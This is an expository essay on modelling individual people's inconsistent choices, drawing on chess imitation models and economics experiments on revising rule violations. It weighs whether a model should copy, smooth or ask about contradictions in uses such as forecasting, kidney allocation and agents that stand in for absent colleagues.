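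Forecasting how two people will interact also requires variety, because the goal is to find the range of likely outcomes. In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) trained models of eight elite players without using any of their games against each other, then simulated thousands of games between every pair. For openings, Hanna measured the share of games that would have to change for the simulated and real patterns to match. One kind of personal model reduced this share from 55% to 44%. Each of the 40,319 other ways to assign the eight identities gave a worse match. Because there were only 25 to 131 real games per pair, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would have shown a mismatch of about 32%.

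The same models barely improved the forecasts of who won, although another kind of personal model helped a little. Hanna also adjusted the sampling to make poor moves less likely. A move worse than the best candidate by the value of one pawn had its odds cut by a factor of about seven. This keeps weak moves out of games between grandmasters, but it would make the method unsuitable for forecasting the players' blunders.

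### Where they do harm

The mistakes that let a coach identify a player also let anyone else do so. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues warn that personal models could unmask people who want to stay anonymous. Using about 20 games, Tang and colleagues' system picked the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time, so even a short record can put someone at risk.

Realistic errors can also help people cheat. Chess websites look for players whose moves are suspiciously like a computer's, and a program that errs like a particular person might escape detection. An opponent could also practice against a model of someone to find their weaknesses without that person knowing. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) considers the ethics of imitating specific people, both in chess and elsewhere. Possible uses outside chess include rehearsing a conversation with a model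 of someone before meeting them, and replacing a person's work with the model's.

A reproduced blunder does little harm in a practice game, but when a model makes decisions in place of a doctor, its errors affect patients. If the doctor chooses the wrong treatment 14% of the time, an exact copy would choose wrongly for about 1,400 of 10,000 patients. Because the copy draws its errors at random, some would occur in cases where the doctor would have been right that day.

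## Asking the person to resolve the contradiction

If the person is still available, a modeller can ask them which of their answers were mistakes. The modeller might show the consultant both estimates for the same task, 80 hours and 30, and let them change either, both or neither. In another version, the person first endorses a general rule, such as "the same description should get the same estimate", and later sees one of their decisions that breaks it. They can then change the decision, withdraw the rule or leave the conflict unresolved. Economists have tested both versions, mostly with gambles, because it is easy to work out which choices between gambles conflict.

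### Six rules and 468 violations

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, count a choice as a mistake if it breaks a rule and the person would not stand by it once they understood what the rule implied. They offered 110 people, mainly students at Ohio State University, six rules from the theory of rational choice:

- Dominance: if one gamble gives a better chance of beating every amount of money, choose it.
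- Consistency: someone who chooses A over B once should always choose A over B.
- Transitivity: someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C.
- Irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from just A and B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Branch independence: if two gambles have a part in common, swapping that part for another common part should not reverse the preference.

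Participants saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles, without the gambles it would apply to. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. They then made 33 choices between gambles that the researchers had selected because people tend to break the rules on them. Finally, they saw each choice that broke a rule they had endorsed, shown next to that rule, and could change whatever they liked.

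| Rule | Endorsed it | Endorsers who broke it | Violations where they changed the choice | Withdrew the rule | Left both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
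| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Endorsing a rule didn't help people follow it. Participants broke endorsed rules 30% of the time and other rules 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The consistency rule most closely matches the repeated kidney questions. When participants saw that they had broken it, they made their answers match in 79% of cases and never simply withdrew the rule. So people who give two different answers to the same question about gambles usually regard one of them as a mistake.

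Across all six rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 violations, withdrew the rule in 13%, and left both the rule and the choices as they were in 37%. In the remaining 3%, they either changed both or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, repeat the 47% and 13% figures correctly but describe them as shares of the subjects whose answers were inconsistent. They are shares of violations, and one person could have many. For example, if one person leaves nine violations alone and another corrects their only one, half of the people have changed their choices but only a tenth of the violations are gone.

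The 47% also depends on which rules the researchers tested most. Dominance accounts for 194 of the 468 violations, and people corrected those least often. Giving the six rules equal weight raises the figure to 57%.

### Showing people two of their own answers

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. They described the same investments in several ways instead of presenting general rules. For example, a student might choose between two investments whose results depended on two chance events in a row, and later between the same two investments with the probabilities already combined. About a quarter of the students who attended both sessions of the experiment initially answered these two questions differently.

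The researchers then showed students pairs of their answers and asked whether it made sense for the two answers to be the same or different. Students could change one answer, both or neither. If their choices formed a cycle (for example, A over B, B over C and C over A), they could rank the options or decline to.

Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible contradictions between differently worded questions fell from 22.4% at the start to 8.4% at the end of the second session. The share of possible circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a choice model and estimated that the variance of the random errors fell by 70%. They found no systematic change in how much risk the students were willing to take, although that estimate was imprecise. On average, reconsidering seems to have reduced random errors without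 changing the students' underlying preferences, which is also what a smoothing model tries to do.

### Pressure to look consistent

People may change an answer because they think the researcher wants them to. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues showed students consistent pairs of answers as well as contradictory ones, in roughly equal numbers. Students revised 46.0% of the contradictory answers but only 1.9% of the consistent ones, so they weren't changing answers merely because they had the chance.

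This check doesn't rule out embarrassment, because only a contradictory pair could embarrass a student. Better evidence against embarrassment comes from the one type of contradiction that did not become less common. It concerned whether a choice should depend on outcomes that could have happened but no longer can. If students had only wanted to look consistent, they would presumably have removed these contradictions too.

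Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether pressure explained the revisions by including the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you should choose C over A". Participants endorsed these absurd rules only 11% of the time. When participants saw that they had broken an absurd rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases, compared with 47% for the sensible rules. People who endorse absurd rules may be unusual, but the gap was similar among those who had endorsed both a rule and its opposite (19% for the absurd rules and 40% for the sensible ones).

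The gap disappeared in an online version with 500 people, which tested only the independence rule. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. They still endorsed the real rule three times as often as its opposite, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But because the revision rates were equal, a modeller couldn't treat the revised choices as evidence that participants agreed with the rule.

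Participants who did worse on a test of trick questions were more likely to change their choices than to withdraw the rule (36% versus 17%). Those who did better were about equally likely to do either. Some people may also use a rule to avoid a hard choice. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants switched to the rule's answer every time and said that the conflicting gambles were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

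### Rules that sound better than they are

A rule can seem obvious in the abstract and less so once someone sees what it requires. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, repeated the experiment with four of the rules and left out the absurd ones, which might have made the others look good by comparison. They also showed the gambles in a way that made the reasons for breaking a rule easier to see. In this example, a random draw decides which column applies:

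| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gamble pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30. The first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so the dominance rule requires choosing the first. But in the last column, someone who took the first gamble gets nothing and sees that the other would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regretting their choice has a reason to take the second gamble.

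The share of participants who endorsed a rule ranged from about 40% to just over 80%, depending on the rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and ended up not endorsing the rule. Nearly 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. Almost half of the participants fitted a clear category, and 52% of those, or about a quarter of all participants, intentionally broke at least one rule.

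The results of the two experiments differ less than they appear to, because the figures cover different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never wanted the rule, and they counted anyone who declined it at the start and then changed nothing as breaking it intentionally. Such a person may have rejected the rule, but may also have preferred to make their own choices or been in a hurry to finish. So neither 47% nor 30% is a general estimate of how often contradictions are mistakes.

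How the researcher explains a conflict can also change the answer. Kuzmics and colleagues offered people $10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball. One box held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and participants could bet on white but not on red. The other held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Betting on white wins 49% of the time, while tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, whatever the mix in the second box.

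Each person made only one bet, so the researchers compared groups instead of asking people to revise. Some groups first watched a video explaining the advantage of the coin. Others watched that video and a second one, which pointed out that the chance of winning is unknown again once the coin has landed. Neither video recommended a bet.

| Bet on white | No video | Video for the coin | Both videos |
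| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The experimenters offered to toss the coin | 37% | 29% | 23% |
| People had to imagine the coin | 45% | 27% | 58% |

The groups had only 44 to 60 people each, but the difference between 27% and 58% is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who hears one accurate argument may therefore settle a question differently from someone who hears two. When people had to imagine the coin, 17% said the videos had made their preference less clear, compared with 3% when the experimenters offered to toss it.

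### Keeping the rule and adding an exception

Someone who sees a conflict between a rule and a case may not want to give up either. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, studied how people deal with contradictions between beliefs about the world. For example, suppose that worried people find it hard to concentrate, and that someone is worried but concentrates easily. When 62 people explained contradictions like this, 83% of their explanations implied changing the general rule, often by adding an exception, such as for people who cope well with worry. The others implied that a stated fact was wrong, for example that the person wasn't worried.

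In another of their studies, 60 people saw several specific statements in place of each general rule. In 67% of cases, they changed more statements than necessary. When one change was enough, they made between two and three on average. The researchers had given them an explanation for each contradiction, which may have encouraged broader changes.

Preferences may work differently from beliefs about worry and concentration, but these results suggest that some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants who changed neither the rule nor the choice may have wanted to add an exception to the rule, which they could not do. The consultant, for example, might say that identical descriptions should get identical estimates unless the client has changed. The modeller would then need to record the client, and should also check a few related cases because other estimates in the record might be out of date.

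### Whether the revisions last

A revision is of little use for predicting later choices if the person would reverse it next week. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions took about an hour, so they can't show whether the corrections lasted. Benjamin and colleagues' students came back after several weeks, but they reconsidered their answers again in the second session, so the low rate of contradictions at the end of it doesn't show how many of the first revisions would have lasted without that second round.

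Some of the improvement might also have happened if nobody had been shown a contradiction. Dohmen and Gerasimou had people choose from the same menus of gambles five times and never pointed out conflicts. The share who broke transitivity fell from 25% in the first round to 12% in the last, and the share who directly reversed a preference between two gambles fell from 60% to 31.5%. Violations of independence fell much less, from 32% to 25%. To find out what the confrontation adds, a researcher would need a comparison group that only answers the questions again.

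People can become more consistent without getting closer to what they want. The average time per decision fell from 21 seconds to 8, which could mean that people had worked out their preferences or remembered their earlier answers.

Sometimes people only need more time to resolve a contradiction. Adding an option that is similar to option A but clearly worse tends to make A more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, let people make a quick choice and then revise it. As people revised, the effect disappeared in one experiment and fell to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when A and its main rival were equally valuable, a choice that more thought is unlikely to settle.

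### Letting people say they are undecided

Some people keep declining to choose when they are asked again. Dohmen and Gerasimou let participants say "I'm not choosing now", which cost them 50 cents or pence if that menu determined their pay. In every round, 15% to 16% of people used this option at least once, even as their other choices became more consistent. On one menu, where both gambles had the same average payoff and awkward probabilities, 20 of the 308 participants declined all five times they saw it.

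A modeller can also learn a lot from a person's indecision. Suppose someone has to choose between two patients who are alike except that one would gain ten more years of life and the other has one more dependent. If they pick the first patient, the modeller learns only that they value a dependent at less than ten years. If they say they can't decide, a dependent must be worth roughly ten years to them.

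This is why reports of indecision made the learner in Flanigan and Si's simulations so much more accurate. With them, about 25 questions were enough to bring the total error in a person's weights below 0.05, less than a third of the error that remained after 100 forced choices. After 25 questions, decisions based on the learned rule lost an average of 0.03% of the value at stake, compared with 1.2% for forced choices and 1.8% when the learner discarded undecided answers.

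The learner could estimate along the way how readily the person would call themselves undecided, so this didn't have to be specified in advance. Forced choices worked better only when the simulated person was undecided about almost everything.

The difference between "I am torn" and "I don't care" hardly mattered for learning the weights, but it matters for what to do next. If someone doesn't care which of two options a model picks, the model doesn't need to raise the contradiction again. If they are torn, asking again may not help, but they may want to decide such cases themselves. Flanigan and Si cite an earlier kidney study in which participants often reported indecision when given the option.

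### Choosing which contradictions to bring back

Asking takes time, and people tire of it. Benjamin and colleagues paid students about $40 per session for a survey that took over an hour in the first session and 53 minutes in the second. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had six conflicts to review on average. They left 31% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, though this difference could be due to chance. In a version that charged people $1 for choosing without the rule, they endorsed more rules and so had more conflicts to review, and the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

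A modeller should therefore ask only about contradictions where the answer would make a difference. A rough measure is

value of asking = number of future cases affected × chance that the model is wrong × cost of each error × chance that the person resolves it

Suppose the consultant includes testing time in some estimates but not others. In this invented example, the inconsistency affects 200 future tasks, and there is a 40% chance that the model handles it wrongly, which would cause a 10-hour error on each task. If asking has a 60% chance of resolving the contradiction, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, it should prevent about 480 hours of error. If the consultant instead estimated a one-off task at 80 hours and then at 30, a model that returns 55 would be off by 25 hours whichever estimate the consultant would stand by, so asking should prevent only about 15 hours of error.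 The 60% comes from choices between gambles and may not suit software estimates, but changing it for both questions would not affect which one to ask first.

The evidence supports a procedure along these lines:

1. Remove contradictions that have another explanation, such as a missing fact or an ambiguous question, and correct the record or the question. Leave small, random differences to the choice model.
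2. Group the remaining contradictions by what they depend on, such as testing time, because one answer may settle many cases. Rank the groups by the value of asking.
3. Bring back about six conflicts in one sitting, starting with the most valuable. Mix in two or three pairs that already agree, to see how often the person changes an answer for no good reason.
4. Show the two answers side by side without calling either a mistake. If the conflict needs explaining, give the arguments on both sides.
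5. Let the person change either answer, keep both and say what makes the cases different, or say that they are torn or don't care.
6. A few weeks later, ask the original questions again among others, without showing the earlier answers. Someone who had tossed a coin to settle ten conflicts, and tossed it again at the retest, would repeat at least nine of the ten answers only about 1% of the time.
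7. Keep the original answers as well as the revised ones. Anyone forecasting what the consultant will write down next week needs the originals, because the consultant won't have the earlier estimate in front of them.

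## Choosing whether to copy, smooth or ask

A modeller who keeps both a person's original answers and their corrections still has to decide which the model should follow. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same choices fit many accounts of what someone wants, so more data won't settle this. Economists face the problem when they try to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) find no consensus on how to do it, and argue that anyone who tries should say which values they are relying on.

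### Are there steady preferences behind the choices?

Many economists assume that people have coherent preferences but that mistakes in reasoning keep people from acting on those preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for the attempt to recover these preferences. The economist treats choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and uses the result as the measure of what is good for that person.

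Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a medical version that Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed in 2001. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments, and the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model in which the patient distorts probabilities and counts losses more than gains, then removes both distortions and chooses with what remains. This goes further than ordinary smoothing, which would leave a steady bias in place.

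Some corrections of this kind are uncontroversial. Households often fail to pick the cheapest supplier of identical electricity, and nobody thinks they want to pay more. Others are harder to make. In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and we have no better reason to choose the midpoint.

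Infante and colleagues deny that there is always a right answer. According to them, purification assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and psychologists have no evidence that such an agent exists. They give the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. Suppose Joe acquires perfect attention, memory, information and self-control, so that he knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He may still have no formula for weighing the two. If his reasoning doesn't rank them, he can take whichever is at the front without breaking any rule of logic. Even Hausman doesn't claim that sound reasoning ranks every pair of options.

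They also question whether the doctor's model corrects any real error, because the patient doesn't hold the false belief it removes. A patient who avoids a 1% risk may act as if it were larger, but would still say it was 1%, because the survey has just given that figure.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the inner agent, by appealing to the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the doubtful psychology. But if two attitudes conflict, that requirement doesn't show which should change.

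Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. An economist mapping unemployment needs one home address for each job seeker, although some people have two and some have none. The economist assigns everyone an address so that the map works, without claiming to have discovered where they really live. In the same way, a doctor could tidy a patient's answers to reach a decision. A modeller who smooths someone's record can defend the result on these grounds, but shouldn't present it to the person as what they really think.

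### Respecting only the choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) make no claims about hidden preferences. Under their criterion, A is better than B for a person only if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the person sometimes picks A and sometimes B, the criterion leaves the two unranked. They prove that any other criterion that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer options.

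The criterion can't rank options in a circle, even for someone whose choices between pairs do. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. The person never chooses an option when one ranked above it is available, so they could not pick any of the three when offered all of them. But people offered three apartments do pick one. If they pick A, they have chosen it with C available, so the criterion doesn't rank C above A. The proof requires the choice among all three to count as evidence.

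This caution is a drawback when people are noisy. Someone who picks A 99% of the time has an 18% chance of choosing B at least once in 20 repeats, and a 63% chance in 100. A single slip leaves the pair unranked, so the criterion ranks fewer pairs as the record grows.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices that people made without taking in what was in front of them. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This mistake isn't evidence that the visitors want to be hit by a car. The same reasoning supports dropping sessions in which someone failed an attention check, but not dropping an answer merely because it is unusual.

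### What the person would stand by

Another approach defers to the person's own later view. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira proposes relying on "confirmed choices", which people say they would want to repeat. An observer would ask Nora which she would now want to repeat, ordering the fruit or taking the cake. If she says the cake, an observer who assumed that planning is wiser than appetite would have misjudged her.

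People often act differently from how they want themselves to act. Ferreira cites a 2012 survey in which Benjamin and co-authors gave 929 people hypothetical choices, such as one between a job that allows more sleep and a job that pays more. They asked people which option they thought they would choose, and then which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed 28% of the time.

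Ferreira accepts that such reports are fallible. People may deceive themselves or the researcher, and the wording can sway them. The order in which someone reflects can matter too, as it may have for the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage had to choose between these gambles, which the economist Maurice Allais had devised:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
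| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Savage took the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, which broke the independence rule in his own theory. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided every prize. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, so only the other 11 mattered. With those 11, both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain money, so he switched to the safer gamble in the second choice and said he had corrected an error.

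Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with how Savage resolved the conflict, but they doubt it was the only correct way. He consulted his feelings about another choice, and someone who started from a different one might have revised the first answer instead.

Bernheim and Rangel raise the more general difficulty that asking people to choose between their own choices produces another choice, also made from a particular point of view. If Nora decides on Sunday whether her Sunday order or her Monday craving should count, she is deciding at a distance from the cake, and whether distance helps is what is in dispute. Asking her a further question about that decision would raise the same problem.

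So trusting a person's judgment on reflection over their original choices is itself a normative assumption. It is easier to defend than most because it gives the person a say in which of their choices to discard, though the case for it is weaker when they have heard only one side or answered in a hurry.

### Like cases and money pumps

One argument for smoothing is that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two patients have identical records and compete against identical rivals, but the first gets a kidney and the second doesn't, only because the second case came up on a different afternoon. The second patient has a fair complaint, and a hospital whose model copied the effects of its expert's moods could not justify the difference.

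The argument applies mainly to decisions that affect other people. Nora wrongs nobody if she takes fruit one day and cake the next. To apply the argument, the modeller must also know which cases are alike. Maria's alternating gifts of laptops, for example, only looked like one case decided in two ways. Consistency also doesn't justify a wrong rule, since a prejudiced expert can apply the same bad standard to every case.

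The other standard argument is that circular preferences can be exploited. Suppose a stand-in has the authority to swap leases for someone who prefers apartment A to B, B to C and C to A, and who would pay $50 for each improvement. It starts with C. A letting agent offers B for $50, then A for another $50, then C for another $50. The stand-in accepts all three and ends up back with C, $150 poorer. The letting agent can then start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. A smoothed model that ranked the apartments A, B, C would accept the first two offers and refuse the third.

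Others can exploit random choices even when the preferences aren't circular. Suppose a stand-in picks A over B 86% of the time, draws a new answer for every offer, and is charged $50 per trade, a fee too small to change the odds. If it holds A, it will accept B after about seven offers on average, then take A back after one or two. Each round trip costs $100. Anyone who gives a copying model the power to trade should therefore limit how often others can ask it the same question.

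But these losses don't prove that a person ought to have a ranking. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who refuses every exchange can't be money-pumped, even though no fixed ranking fits their behaviour because what they keep depends on what they started with. A stand-in could also follow a simple rule against paying to get back something it has given up. Most models don't trade, so they can forecast someone's circular tastes without losing that person any money.

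### Does copying respect the person?

The case for copying a person's inconsistencies starts from the premise that the modeller has no authority to overrule them. Thoma (2020) credits the traditional approach in welfare economics with humility about what is in other people's interests. An essay on the LSE blog extends this humility to inconsistent choices. Desires for health or tasty food are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade one off against the other. Someone who trades them off differently on different days may not have made a mistake, so an observer should presume each choice was sound unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a false belief.

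Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that putting different kinds of value on a single utility scale doesn't solve the problem of comparing them. A person who gives different answers to the same question may be facing a real conflict, and a model that always gives their more common answer would hide that conflict.

These are good reasons to keep the conflict visible, but weaker reasons for having a model draw answers at random. Someone who chooses B one day does so after thinking about that day's case, whereas the model chooses B because of a random number. If respecting people means doing what they would have done in this case, smoothing does that more often than drawing at random, just as the likeliest move matched the chess player's next move more often than a random draw did.

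Asking seems to avoid overruling anyone, but whoever asks still influences which contradictions disappear, and how. The circle of apartments can be broken in three places:

| Preference to reverse | Resulting ranking |
| --- | --- |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

Each apartment comes first in one of the rankings. If the person picked C over A only six times in ten, and the favourite in each of the other two pairs eight times in ten, reversing C over A changes the fewest answers. That is a sensible default, but it assumes that frequent choices should take priority over rare ones. A researcher who shows the person only A and C, and asks them to think again, has already decided which preference should change. It would be fairer to show all three choices and let the person leave them unchanged, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants did with more than a third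 of their conflicts.

### What counts as an error in each use

Whether a departure from someone's usual answer is an error depends on what the model is for, and so does who suffers from it.

| Use | What counts as an error | Who bears it | Default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting the person's answers | Probabilities that don't match how often the person gives each answer | Whoever plans around the forecast | Copy |
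| Voting or speaking for the person | An answer the person would disown | The person, and anyone who relies on the answer | Ask |
| Applying an expert's policy | A wrong judgment about the case | Patients, clients or defendants | Smooth, after checking for bias |
| Training an assistant | Behaviour the user doesn't want | The user, and people the assistant deals with | Smooth, and ask about recurring conflicts |

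Smoothing can make a forecast of a vote wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 voters would each vote yes on a proposal 55% of the time, and the other 40 would each vote yes 5% of the time. On average, 33 of the first group and two of the second vote yes, so the proposal fails with 35% support. If each voter's stand-in always gives the voter's more likely answer, the proposal passes with 60%. If each stand-in instead answers at random, using its voter's probability of voting yes, the expected total is correct.

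A pollster should therefore copy people's inconsistencies. But if a model casts real votes, a voter has a legitimate complaint when it votes against them because of a random draw, even if the total comes out right. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, calls faithful representation a prerequisite for letting an AI agent negotiate on someone's behalf. It tests whether models can predict the full spread of opinion in a group, which is the right test for a forecast. But faithful representation isn't enough to justify acting for someone, just as being able to predict a spouse's vote perfectly doesn't give a person the right to cast it.

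A stand-in that answers for someone also has to handle repeated questions. If it samples a new answer each time and gives a particular answer 14% of the time, a colleague who wants that answer has a 53% chance of getting it at least once in five tries. The stand-in should give the same answer every time, report how divided the person's record is, and refer important questions back to the person.

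When a firm or hospital applies an expert's policy, the people who bear the errors never agreed to be subject to the expert's moods, and they gain nothing from having those moods copied. Smoothing also often makes the judgments more accurate. The exception is an expert who departs from the usual policy in response to something the model can't see.

An assistant's errors mostly affect its user, so the user's own view of what counts as an error should carry the most weight. *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives the example of wanting a certain amount of social contact in an average week. An observer could correct this as an inconsistent attitude to company, or accept it as a legitimate preference about the week as a whole. Suppose the user accepts a dinner invitation on Tuesday and declines one on Thursday. An assistant that smooths out the difference might learn to accept every invitation,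 while one that counts the user's evenings out would treat the two choices as consistent.

### Imitating a named person

Smoothing and copying can both misrepresent the person, which is more serious when other people know whose views the model is supposed to express. If the model stands in for a colleague, smoothing can make them look certain when they are hesitant, and copying can present a prejudice or careless remark as their opinion even though they would now reject it.

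Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) say in *From Role to Person* that an agent representing an absent person at work should never impersonate them or commit to actions on their behalf. Their main concern is for the colleague who receives a doubtful answer. The agent may have an inaccurate picture of the person, the colleague may not know what the person thinks, or the language model may have made something up. The colleague can't tell which without reaching the absent person, and so has little chance to learn when the agent is reliable.

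If the person's record is contradictory, the agent may also have correctly reproduced an answer the person gives only one time in seven. Andersson and Elmqvist recommend separating what the person wrote from what the agent inferred, linking answers to their source documents, and making it easy for colleagues to raise doubts with the real person. They developed these ideas while designing such a system and have not tested them. Where the documents conflict, the agent should show both sides.

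Another risk is that a language model may fill gaps in a person's record with assumptions about their group. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 make everyday decisions as invented characters of different races, gender identities and political views. They found 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. In 20 situations that offered a formal and an informal option, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters.

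The researchers deliberately searched for such differences, so the 506 situations don't show how common they are. The characters were also invented, and a long record of a real person's decisions might reduce the influence of stereotypes. But when the record is evenly split, a small assumption about the person's group could change the answer. A modeller can check for this by changing the person's stated race or gender and seeing whether the stand-in's answers change.

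Andersson and Elmqvist treat the consent of the person an agent represents as a separate and equally pressing question. Consent should at least be specific to the use. A consultant who lets a firm forecast their estimates hasn't agreed to let a stand-in quote estimates to clients or keep working after the consultant leaves. The consultant also needs a way to inspect and correct what the stand-in says in their name. Otherwise, they may be blamed for contradictions they would have resolved if asked.

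### A hard kidney choice

Suppose a hospital is considering a kidney-allocation model built from one person's judgments. Given one hard pair of patients, the person picked Patient A over Patient B 43 times out of 50 (86%). The model will face 100 choices that look just like this one. It could always pick A, choose at random with the same odds, or ask the person to choose.

The results depend on why the person sometimes picked B. The table counts how many of the 100 decisions would be wrong by the person's own standards:

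| Why the person sometimes picks B | Always pick A | Draw at random | Refer back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slips: they stand by A every time | 0 | 14 | 0 with care, about 14 if they answer as before |
| A missing fact: B really is their choice in 14 of the cases | 14 | 24 | Close to 0 if they see the fact |
| They are torn, and accept either answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 24 in the middle row comes from two kinds of error. The draw picks B in about 12 of the 86 cases where the person would choose A, and it picks A in about 12 of the 14 cases where they would choose B.

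Drawing at random therefore never produces fewer errors than always picking A. Its only advantage is in the last row, where it gives about 14 kidneys to patients like B, who would otherwise get none. The odds are hard to justify, even if giving B some chance may seem fairer. A fair lottery would give each patient an even chance if their claims were equal, and if A has the stronger claim, A should get the kidney. Someone could defend a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim, but the 14% measures how often one person changed their answer, not how strong B's claim is.

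Always picking A follows what Bernheim and Rangel call the preponderance criterion, which goes with what a person ordinarily chooses and disregards the exceptions. They object that there are many ways to count how often someone chooses something, because an analyst can create more situations by varying trivial details. This matters less here, because the person judged the same pair every time. They also object that the rare answer may come from the occasions when the person was thinking most clearly. Boerstler and colleagues' participants took longer over their unusual answers, which might reflect better thinking or only more hesitation, so the hospital has a reason to ask.

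The hospital should show the person the split and ask what, if anything, was different about the seven occasions. Asking them to choose between the same pair again would only add a 51st answer with the same odds as before. The hospital should have this conversation before a kidney becomes available, because there won't be time to reflect afterwards. One conversation could settle all 100 choices. If the person names a relevant fact, the modeller can add it to the record. If they say the seven answers were slips, the model can pick A every time.

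If the person says they are torn, asking them 100 more times won't help, and the decision shouldn't rest on their feelings. The patients bear the consequences and are entitled to a rule the hospital can explain to them. Whoever is responsible for the allocation policy should choose a tie-breaking rule, or openly adopt a lottery, and apply it to everyone in the same position. If nobody can reach the person in time, picking A, their usual answer, is the better fallback, provided the hospital has already checked that answer for bias.

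## Testing the model against the person's own consistency

A model that matches 73% of someone's answers could be mediocre or almost as good as possible, depending on how consistently the person would repeat their own answers. Researchers therefore often report normalised accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the person divided by the person's agreement with themselves. If a model matches 72% of someone's answers and the person matches 80% of them on a retest, the model's normalised accuracy is 72/80, or 90%.

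The aim is reasonable, since a model shouldn't score lower for failing to predict changes that the person couldn't have predicted either. But the ratio can be high for a model that has learned little or nothing about the person.

### Why 100% is not a perfect score

Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a retest agreement of 50%. Any model will match about half of their answers, so its normalised accuracy will be about 100%.

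Very different models can also get the same ratio. Suppose someone has a usual answer to each of many yes-or-no questions and gives it 90% of the time, so their retest agreement is 82%. The table compares three models of this person. The first gives each answer with the same probability as the person does. The second always gives the person's usual answer. The third does the same except on a tenth of the questions, where it always gives the opposite answer.

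| | Exact copy | Steady, right every time | Steady, wrong on a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches with one answer by the person | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Normalised accuracy | 100% | 110% | 100% |
| Agreement with itself on a rerun | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Matches between most common answers, if person and model each answer five times | 98% | 99% | 89% |

The exact copy and the model with wrong answers have the same normalised accuracy. A tester can tell them apart only by repeating the questions to both the person and the model. The middle column goes above 100% because a steady model can match a person more often than they match themselves, as in the chess example.

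### Stand-ins for 1,052 Americans

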